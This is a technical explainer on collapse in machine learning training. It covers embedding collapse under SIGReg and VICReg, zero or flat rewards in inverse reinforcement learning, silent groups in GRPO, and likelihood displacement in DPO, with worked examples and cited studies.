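Contrastive methods push apart the embeddings of examples that should differ, as Hadsell and colleagues did with dissimilar images, but they don't always prevent partial collapse. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues, 2026) points out that many randomly chosen pairs are uninformative when embeddings have many dimensions, so some dimensions can collapse.

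SIGReg tests the shape of the whole distribution of embeddings by projecting them onto random directions and measuring how far the projections depart from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Constant embeddings fail this test in every direction. The embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fail it along the direction (1, −1), where both project to 0.

On the ten-class image task, Terver and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 91.0 percent with SIGReg and 90.1 percent with VICReg. SIGReg was easier to tune because it has one weight instead of two. Its accuracy averaged 89.2 percent across the settings they tried, compared with 84.9 percent for VICReg. With both VICReg weights set to 100, accuracy was 10 percent, no better than guessing.

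Kappiyath and colleagues show that these methods have related targets, each with the highest possible entropy under some limit on scale. Without such a limit, a network could raise the entropy just by stretching its embeddings. If the mean is zero and the total variance is fixed, the highest-entropy distribution is the Gaussian that SIGReg aims for, and VICReg encourages the same variances and covariances. If all embeddings have the same length, the highest-entropy distribution is an even spread over a sphere, which contrastive learning favours.

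A stop-gradient, by contrast, does not constrain the spread. Many methods combine it with a target network whose weights are a slow moving average of the trained network's weights. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* explains that this can fail because the two networks drift together, so the target remains stable but becomes less informative. In its experiments, an encoder trained on 100,000 sentences to predict the embeddings of hidden words from the surrounding text. After step 9,340, the average cosine similarity between embeddings of different texts rose to about 1, so nearly all of them pointed the same way. This happened in all five runs with different samples of text, but not in an image model trained with a matched recipe.

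### Measuring collapse on paraphrases

In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) measured what happens without any safeguard. They embedded 300 pairs of paraphrases with a frozen language model and trained a small network to map the two embeddings in each pair to the same 64 numbers. They repeated the training with a reward for a large log determinant of the covariance matrix. The log determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the variances along the principal directions, so it falls without limit as any variance approaches zero. The results for GPT-2 were as follows.

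| Loss | Pair error | Effective rank, out of 64 | Feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 0.0000 | 16.0 | 0.006 |
| Matching with log-determinant term | 0.0149 | 58.5 | 4,991 |

Across seven language models, matching alone left an effective rank between 14 and 42, while adding the log-determinant term raised it to between 57 and 60. The network trained on matching alone had the lower pair error, but it had lost more directions and its embeddings had shrunk almost to a point. With the log-determinant term, the pair error was 0.0149, which is tiny relative to the embeddings' variance of 4,991. The variance is so large because the log determinant keeps rising as embeddings grow, so the term prevents collapse but does not constrain their scale.

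Effective rank doesn't show whether the directions are useful. In a separate test, Grant and Wang compared embedding similarity with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.43 without training, 0.58 with a contrastive loss and 0.62 with VICReg.

### When a constant encoder still wins

A variance floor is only a penalty, so an encoder that violates it can still minimize the total loss. Lee proves that every constant encoder, paired with the best predictor, has a total loss of λ(γ − √ε), where λ is the weight on the floor. With Lee's settings of λ = 25, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is 24.75. The floor rules out constant encoders only if some other encoder has a lower total loss.

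For example, take an encoder whose dimensions all have standard deviation s, and let p be its prediction error at s = 1. Shrinking the embeddings reduces the error in proportion to s², so for s up to about 1 the total loss is

p s² + λ(1 − √(s² + ε))

With p = 8 and λ = 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.099 at s = 0, so the constant encoder minimizes the loss despite the floor. Among encoders of this kind, this happens whenever p is at least λ/(2√ε), which is 5 for λ = 0.1 and 1,250 for Lee's setting of λ = 25. Below that threshold, the embeddings may still shrink partway. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.31, below the intended 1.

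Batch size imposes another limit. Lee shows that both VICReg penalties can reach zero only if the batch contains more examples than the embedding has dimensions. Lee's robot-control model used batches of 64 and embeddings of 256 dimensions, so the embeddings in each batch could vary along at most 63 directions.

### Variation that does not depend on the context

Embeddings can also vary for the wrong reasons. The law of total variance divides the variance of an embedding z into two parts, where c is the context:

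Var(z) = E[Var(z | c)] + Var(E[z | c])

Overall variance is the sum of the variation within each context and the variation between the averages of different contexts. A constraint on overall variance restricts only this sum.

Suppose a text is equally likely to be about medicine or law, and its embedding is a single number that is always 1 or −1.

| Encoder | Chance of 1 for medicine | Chance of 1 for law | Variance within topics | Variance between topics | Total |
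|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the topic | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly follows it | 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Ignores it | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three encoders satisfy a variance floor of 1, although the last carries no information about the topic. Its output might depend on whether the text has an even number of words. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* proves a similar result for SIGReg. If an embedding is Gaussian noise plus a small signal from the context, the SIGReg penalty and the information about the context both approach zero as the signal does.

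A loss for predicting the embedding from the topic would favour the encoder that follows the topic, which has an error of 0, over the one that ignores it, which has an error of 1. But this works only when the context determines the next word, and in the earlier example, "the cat ate the" does not. If "mouse" and "bird" are equally likely and their embeddings are 1 and −1, the best single prediction is 0, which has an error of 1. Giving both words the same embedding removes the error, but also the difference between them. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* gives this as the reason that its text encoder collapsed while the image model did not.

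Terver and colleagues encountered a related failure in a model that plans routes between two rooms. With all its training terms, the model reached the goal in 97 percent of trials. Success fell to 1 percent without the term that required the network to infer the agent's action from successive embeddings, even with the variance and covariance terms. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations. For example, the network could encode the wall's position, which varies between trials but is easy to predict within one, and leave out the agent's position.

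Self-other overlap has the same weakness. In the example with Bob, setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the activation a variance of 1, so a variance floor would not prevent training from removing the distinction between the model and Bob. Preserving that distinction requires a term that depends on it, such as a capability term measured on tasks where the model and Bob hold different beliefs.

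## Rewards that are zero or too flat to train on

A constant reward carries no information about which behaviour is better, just as a constant embedding carries none about its input. A reward-learning method can produce a constant reward by settling on zero. A similar problem can arise later, during policy training, when the reward ranks answers correctly but scores them so similarly that the policy barely improves.

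Researchers first encountered zero rewards in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which takes records of expert behaviour, such as driving or flying a helicopter, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy a key issue because any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this set includes the reward that is zero everywhere.

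### A reward of zero fits any demonstration

Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left or right, and the demonstrator always turns left. If the two turns earn rewards L and R, turning left is optimal when

L ≥ R

The rewards (1, 0) satisfy this condition, but so do (0.001, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 0). The last two would also satisfy it if the demonstrator had always turned right or had tossed a coin each time. A method that only checks the condition can't distinguish (1, 0) from the others, so this is a case of collapse among ties.

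The same thing happens in tasks with many steps. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the condition for a task with a finite number of states as

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

Here r lists the reward of each state, P* holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's action, and Pₐ holds the same probabilities under action a. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹ r is the total discounted reward that the expert collects from each starting state, and the first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where action a leads. If every state has the reward c, the total is c/(1 − γ) from every starting state. Where an action leads then makes no difference, so the left side is zero and the condition holds for any expert.

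### Maximizing the gap to the next-best action

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, one that separates it as far as possible from the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues restate Ng and Russell's linear programme, which sums the gap between the values of the expert's action and the next-best action over all states, and maximizes this sum minus λ Σ|r|. Every reward must stay between −r_max and r_max. Without that bound the problem would have no solution, since doubling every reward doubles the gap. The penalty λ Σ|r| favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states, on the view that a simpler reward is more likely to be meaningful.

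With r_max = 1, the programme for the robot at the fork maximizes

L − R − λ(|L| + |R|)

If L = x and R = −x, this equals 2x(1 − λ), so everything depends on whether λ is below 1.

| λ | Best rewards (L, R) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 0.99 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| 1 | any with L ≥ 0 ≥ R | 0 to 2 |
| 1.01 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The penalty was meant to select a simple reward, but a slightly too large penalty selects the zero reward, which is the simplest. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has a threshold λ_max, which they compute from the slopes of the gap term at r = 0, and that the zero reward is optimal at or above it. The change at the fork is abrupt because the absolute value has the same slope however small the reward is. The squared weight penalty on the hinge loss could only shrink the gap, because its slope approaches zero as the weights do.

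Zhu and colleagues recommend setting λ just below the threshold, which they find by repeatedly halving the search interval, because this gives the simplest reward that is still useful. This setting is close to the point where the reward collapses to zero, but the risk is manageable because the threshold can be computed and a zero reward is easy to notice. On a 16-by-16 grid with a known true reward, using λ = 2 and r_max = 100, they recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. The best action under the recovered reward matched the true best action in 94 percent of the squares.

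A demonstrator with changing goals causes a collapse that no choice of λ can fix. If the demonstrator at the fork sometimes turns left and sometimes right, and the method treats both choices as optimal, the rewards must satisfy L ≥ R and R ≥ L, so the gap is zero. Any positive λ then makes (0, 0) the only solution, which means the collapse is at the optimum. Zhu and colleagues encountered this with an agent that chases one target after another around a grid, where the original programme is likely to return zero. They split the record wherever the target changes and learn a separate reward for each piece. This requires knowing when the target changes, which they supplied in their example.

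### Margins, norms and likelihoods

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the overall size of the reward and maximize the expert's margin over a growing list of other policies. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Each policy then has a list μ of the discounted feature totals it collects on average. Their method finds weights w that maximize t subject to

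w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(j) + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

Zero weights satisfy the constraints only when t is at most 0, so any weights that put the expert strictly ahead allow a larger t. Suppose the features at the fork record a left turn and a right turn. The expert's totals are (1, 0), and a policy that chooses at random has (0.5, 0.5). The best weights are about (0.71, −0.71), with a margin of 0.71.

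Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, cite a proof that, for their margin method, the constraint ‖w‖ ≤ 1 is equivalent to ‖w‖ = 1, so it does not lead to a tiny w. If weights shorter than length 1 give a positive margin, scaling them up to length 1 gives a larger one.

Abbeel and Ng then train a policy on the new reward, add it to the list and repeat. At the fork, that policy always turns left, as the expert does. No weights can now give the expert a higher reward than every policy on the list, so the best margin is 0, and the zero reward also achieves it. The collapse is harmless here because the method stops once the margin is small and returns the policies it has found. Some mixture of them performs nearly as well as the expert under any reward built from the features. Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that the method recovers the expert's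 actual reward, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to inspect that reward or use it elsewhere.

Maximum margin planning, which Arora and Doshi also review, requires a larger margin the further a policy's behaviour departs from the demonstration. A route that leaves the demonstrated path for ten steps must score further below that path than a route that leaves it for one step. A reward of zero gives all routes the same score, so it meets none of these margins.

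*Maximum entropy* methods exclude zero in another way, by modelling how often the demonstrator chooses each action. In the simplest case the chance of turning left is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(R − L))

If the demonstrator turns left nine times out of ten, the record is most likely under a reward gap L − R of log 9, or about 2.2. The log-likelihood is then −3.25, compared with −6.93 for rewards of zero, which predict an even split. Rewards of zero fit best only if the demonstrator chose left and right equally often. If the record contains only left turns, the method keeps widening the gap, as the log loss does, so it needs a limit on reward size to prevent unbounded growth rather than shrinkage to zero. The likelihood also doesn't determine the overall level of the rewards, since (2.2, 0) and (7.2, 5) predict the same behaviour.

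### Maximizing the gap to a policy known to be worse

Likelihood methods depend on an assumption about how people choose. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, avoid one. They first find the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal or close to it, and then choose a reward from the set by maximizing

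r · (d_expert − d_worse)

where d lists the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The worse policy can simply choose actions at random. At the fork, the shares are (1, 0) for the expert and (0.5, 0.5) for random turns, so the objective is (L − R)/2. It is 0 for (0, 0) and for (7, 7), and positive for every reward that favours turning left.

The first step alone would not have been enough, because the set always contains zero. Requiring the expert to be closer to optimal makes this worse, since it removes useful rewards but never zero. In tests on random environments with ten states and two actions, where the true rewards were 1.0 and 0.9, the programme generally came closer to the right behaviour than a likelihood-based method did.

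The same framework accepts comparisons, in which a person says which of two attempts is better. Contradictory comparisons lead back to a zero reward, as they did with the perceptron loss. Kim and colleagues allow some slack in each comparison, so a contradiction no longer forces a tie. Where the feedback supports it, they also suggest requiring the preferred attempt's reward to be higher by at least a positive δ. This minimum-gap constraint excludes every reward with a tie. Two contradictory comparisons cannot both meet it, so using it requires consistent data or some way to know how strong each preference is. In their tests, graded comparisons helped more than plain choices between two attempts.

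Fixing the total, for example by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, is a simpler way to rule out zero, but it still allows flat rewards. At the fork, it excludes (0, 0) but allows (0.5, 0.5), which is just as uninformative. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this normalization in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They note that the uniform reward remains in the set and that a solver may return it, depending on how the solver breaks ties. They again choose a reward by its gap to a baseline policy. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning.

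Their setting has several demonstrators, none of them good. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knows how to use only one portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy scores below the maximum under the learned reward, where 0 is ideal.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to a baseline policy | 0.389 | 0.043 |
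| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy barely improved because it gives more reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most of the portals. A second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, arithmetic problems that require five tools, and demonstrators who each knew one tool. On average, the scores learned by the gap method put a correct answer above one with a small mistake 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.3 percent for maximum entropy. A constant reward would get 50 percent, so a reward that has not collapsed can be worse than one that has. The gap method requires an upper limit on how bad each demonstrator is, which a developer may have to guess in practice.

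### A reward that fits the expert and is flat elsewhere

Even when constant rewards are excluded, a learned reward can still be constant over most of what a policy might do. Castro, Li and Zhang prove that a learned reward can make the expert's behaviour optimal without reflecting large differences among worse behaviours. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0 and −100, and the expert always takes the first. Learned rewards of 1, 0 and 0 are fully consistent with the expert's behaviour, but they give a harmless mistake and a disastrous one the same reward.

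Their remedy is to collect demonstrations from people of different skill and maximize the margins between the ranks. They tested it in a room where even rows were better than odd ones, though the expert's route did not reveal this. Policies trained on the resulting rewards scored at least 20 percent better than those from Abbeel and Ng's method. The experiment is small, and Castro, who wrote the paper in 2011, posted it eight years later with a warning that it was not ready to send out for review.

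The rewards (1, 0, 0) are good enough to train a policy that already takes the first action fairly often. A policy that almost never takes it receives 0 nearly every time and has almost nothing to learn from. Whether a reward is flat therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward.

### Low reward variance and slow improvement

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, work out the consequences for language models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure that with the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over answers that the policy itself would give to a prompt:

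Var(r) = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between two answers. Let p be the probability of the better answer and g the difference in reward. The policy sets p through a number called a logit. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that logit is p(1 − p)g, and the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)g².

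| Probability of the better answer | Reward difference | Variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The gradient is small in both the second and third rows. In the second, the reward model scores the answers almost equally. In the third, it scores them very differently, but the policy rarely gives the better one. If a policy has a separate logit for every answer, the norm of the gradient cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward, so low reward variance guarantees a nearly flat objective. The KL penalty does not help at the start of training, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model.

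A small initial slope might not matter if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time. Their theorem covers any language model that generates text one token at a time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount is at least a constant times

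V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the length of the answers and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The real delay can be longer. In the two-answer case, shrinking g enough to cut the variance by 1,000 makes the slope about 32 times smaller.

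This is a case of training collapse. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but real training estimates gradients from samples, which adds noise to an already weak signal.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Because accuracy and variance are separate properties, an accurate reward model may train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers. One reward model ranks all of them correctly, but its scores differ by only a millionth from one answer to the next. Another gives the best answer a score of 1 and ranks the other 99 in reverse order, all close to 0. It correctly orders only the 99 pairs that include the best answer, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is 2 percent. Yet training on it quickly raises the probability of the best answer, as long as the policy sometimes produces that answer. Razin and colleagues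 prove that for any starting policy with a separate logit for each answer, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one trains it quickly.

To test whether this matters outside such constructions, they used a strong existing reward model to stand in for true human preferences and trained five reward models on comparisons it had labelled. The five differed in how many comparisons included answers from the policy they were going to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking, but its scores were closer together. They put all the rewards on the same scale before measuring the variance.

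| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

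The squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward. For roughly the first two passes, training on some of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

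These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and flat, so the negative sign is not a general rule, as they acknowledge. The best predictor of the gain in true reward was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance determines how fast a policy changes, and accuracy determines whether those changes raise the true reward. With longer training, the learned reward models lost their advantage. The true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit the models' errors.

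The table also suggests a remedy, which is to train the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own answers. This doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, because the reward model learned to separate the answers the policy actually gives. It also lowered accuracy on other answers, which may matter once the policy has changed. Multiplying all rewards by a constant is a weaker remedy. It raises the variance but weakens the KL penalty in proportion, and it cannot help with an answer the policy almost never gives.

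### Flat for one policy and steep for another

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and another does the same for B. Policy 1 produces A a fifth of the time and B once in 10,000 attempts, and policy 2 does the reverse.

| | Variance if only A is rewarded | Variance if only B is rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
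| Policy 2 | 0.0001 | 0.16 |

Each reward model works well for one policy and is nearly useless for the other, even though the reward models are the same in every row. Razin and colleagues proved a theorem based on this construction and found the same pattern with four public reward models and language models from two families. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between language models. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score cannot show this dependence on the policy.

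The name *reward collapse* refers to an earlier, different finding. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward models trained for long enough on ranked lists of answers give the same distribution of scores for every prompt. With three answers, scores limited to between 0 and 1, and the usual log loss on each pair, the optimal scores are always 1, 0.5 and 0. Those scores may suit three poems of decreasing quality, but not "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" as answers to a question about the capital of France, where the last two are equally wrong. The scores vary widely within each prompt, so a policy can learn from them, but they lose the information about how the spread should differ between prompts. Song and colleagues restored it by letting the loss depend on the type of prompt.

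### Groups in which every answer earns the same reward

On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the reward is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many developers train on them with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It needs no critic. The policy answers each prompt G times, and the advantage of answer i is

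Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If seven of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid computing 0/0. The rewards in such a *silent group* have no effect on the policy, although a KL penalty can still pull the policy toward the reference model.

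Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward, sometimes too much, as in the slide-deck experiment. It has no effect when the rewards are identical, because the differences are still zero.

If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the G answers are independent, the chance of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of a correct answer | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
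|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 80% or 20% | 16.8% | 2.8% | below 0.01% |
| 90% or 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% or 5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 99% or 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

Groups that provide no training signal therefore become more common as training succeeds. If a batch has 512 prompts with eight responses each, and each response is correct with probability 0.95, only about 172 of the 512 groups provide any signal.

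A silent group in one sample does not prove that the true slope is zero. At p = 0.95, the reward variance is 0.0475, which is small but positive. The experiments of Razin and colleagues used a method that compares each answer with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. With this method, silent groups introduce no bias because the remaining groups make up for them on average, but they waste computation and make the update noisier. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which also changes how much weight prompts of different difficulty receive.

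### Resampling, larger groups and substitute advantages

The most direct remedy is to replace groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a modified version of GRPO, does this through *dynamic sampling*, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. At p = 0.95 and G = 8, this takes about three groups for each one kept. Yu and colleagues found that the extra sampling did not slow training much, because a few very long answers account for most of the waiting time and the policy needed fewer updates. When they added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 42 to 50 percent. Its effect without the other changes could be different, and the exam has only 30 questions.

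Resampling keeps the batch full, but mostly with prompts of medium difficulty. A problem the policy solves half the time passes the filter 99 percent of the time, while one it solves once in a hundred attempts passes only 8 percent of the time. The policy therefore seldom learns from the problems where it could improve most.

Adaptive methods give such problems more attempts. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide a fixed total number of answers among problems, giving more to those where a mixed group is both likely and useful. Some hard problems received 93 attempts, which raises the chance of a mixed group from 8 to 61 percent for a problem with a 1 percent success rate. The share of non-zero gradients rose by 20 to 40 percent, and average scores on mathematics tests rose by 2 to 4 points. Li and colleagues estimate that matching these results with the same number of attempts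 for every prompt would take about twice the computation.

A third option is to keep the silent groups and assign them an advantage from another source. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) give positive advantages to groups that are all correct and negative ones to groups that are all wrong. They adjust the size of each token's advantage according to how uncertain the policy was at that token. Their method raised accuracy by up to 8.6 points over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks and also outperformed versions that discard silent groups. The three methods' gains are not directly comparable because the models, baselines and tests all differ.

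Substitute advantages have a weakness that the other two avoid, because nothing in the group shows which answer is better. Penalizing eight wrong answers makes them less likely but doesn't show which answers should become more likely, so the policy may shift to other wrong ones. When all eight are correct, rewarding them reinforces what the policy already does, which can speed up its loss of entropy.

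### When silence is harmless

If a group gives no training signal because the policy has solved the task, there is little left to learn. At a success rate of p = 0.999, perfect performance would raise the average reward by only 0.001, so it makes sense to move the computation to harder prompts. Developers can recognize this case by counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, since a single count would combine successes with failures.

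An all-correct group is a good sign only if the checker is sound. A test that accepts every program gives every answer a reward of 1, so the group provides no training signal even if half the programs fail in use. With an all-wrong group, the lack of a signal can be helpful. If the reference answer is wrong, correct solutions all earn 0, and the policy doesn't learn the error. Making 93 attempts at that problem makes it more likely that some answer matches the faulty reference and earns a reward.

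Rare failures are the hardest for safety training to correct. If a policy gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain no harmful answer and provide no training signal, so training almost never corrects the failure. Over a million requests, the same policy would still give about 1,000 harmful answers.

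## Preference training that drives both answers' probabilities toward zero

Training a policy on a learned reward takes two stages, one for the reward model and one for the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them by training the policy directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a strong model has chosen one answer and rejected the other. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, and during training both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling faster. Researchers call the drop in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*.

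### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the usual goal of maximizing the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best policy for a reward r is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

so any policy implies a reward for every answer. The standard model of human comparisons assumes that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The term β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Let Δw and Δl be the amounts by which the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers differ from their values under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

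−log σ(m), with m = β(Δw − Δl)

This is the log loss applied to the margin m. Its gradient is

−β σ(−m)(g_w − g_l)

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The weight σ(−m) is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.007 at 5, so the update fades as the margin grows.

With β = 0.1, two very different outcomes have the same margin.

| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
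|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| −10 | −12 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the chosen answer has become 2.7 times as likely. In the second, it has become about 22,000 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Both rows have the same loss, so this is a case of collapse among ties. They also have the same gap, so a minimum-gap constraint would not help.

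### Measured log-probabilities

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on human comparisons of chatbot answers. On held-out data, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35. The gap widened by 14.45, as the loss requires, but the chosen answers became about 147,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, while that of the model's own most likely outputs rose by 5.85.

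These drops are smaller per token. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so in a 100-token answer, a drop of 11.90 leaves a typical token with about 89 percent of its earlier probability. The size of the drop also depends on the model and the data. On the same comparisons, the log-probability of chosen answers fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of similar size. With another dataset, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B.

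Once an answer's probability starts to fall, it may keep falling. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked the probabilities of individual answers while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63 percent became less likely again in each of the next three passes. In a smaller model trained on other data, the figure was 35.57 percent.

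A fall in the chosen answer's probability is not always a problem. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that when both answers come from a model still in training, it is unclear whether the chosen one should become more likely. The fall is more worrying when the chosen answer is a correct proof or comes from a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues also recorded runs in which both probabilities rose, which would be dangerous in safety training because the model would become more likely to give the harmful answer it was meant to avoid.

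### Shared gradients between similar answers

Yuan and colleagues attribute these joint movements to *gradient entanglement*. To a first approximation, one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by

chosen: C(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

rejected: C(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is positive. The product g_w · g_l appears in both lines because both answers depend on the same weights. It is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. If it exceeds ‖g_w‖², the chosen answer falls.

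For example, let g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). Their inner product is 2, ‖g_w‖² is 1 and ‖g_l‖² is 5, so with C = 1 the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected answer's by −3. The gap widens by 2 although both fall. If the gradients are swapped, the changes are +3 and +1, so both rise.

The gradients for the two answers tend to be similar when the answers share many words. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely during training. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". In another version, where the answers shared words before and after the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed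 in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were closely aligned.

A calculation for one shared word shows how this can lower the chosen answer's probability. The slope of a word's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the word's probability. Suppose "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". DPO pushes the word's logit up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.2 in the second, so if the two contexts share the logit, the net push is −0.1. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for answers that differ in one word, assuming that each later shared word is at least as likely in the chosen answer as in the rejected one. The chosen answer's differing word still becomes more likely, but if the shared ending is long enough, its drop in probability can outweigh that gain.

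Preferred and rejected image descriptions often share words too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that when a rejected caption names most objects correctly, lowering its probability also makes the correct names less likely. The model may then rely more on common word patterns than on the image.

### Where the softmax moves probability

Entanglement explains why the chosen answer's probability falls, but not where that probability goes. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely output moves probability mainly to the most likely output, and other outputs can lose probability as well. Mouiche and Bahi attribute this shift to the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1. They build on earlier work by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, who named it the *squeezing effect*.

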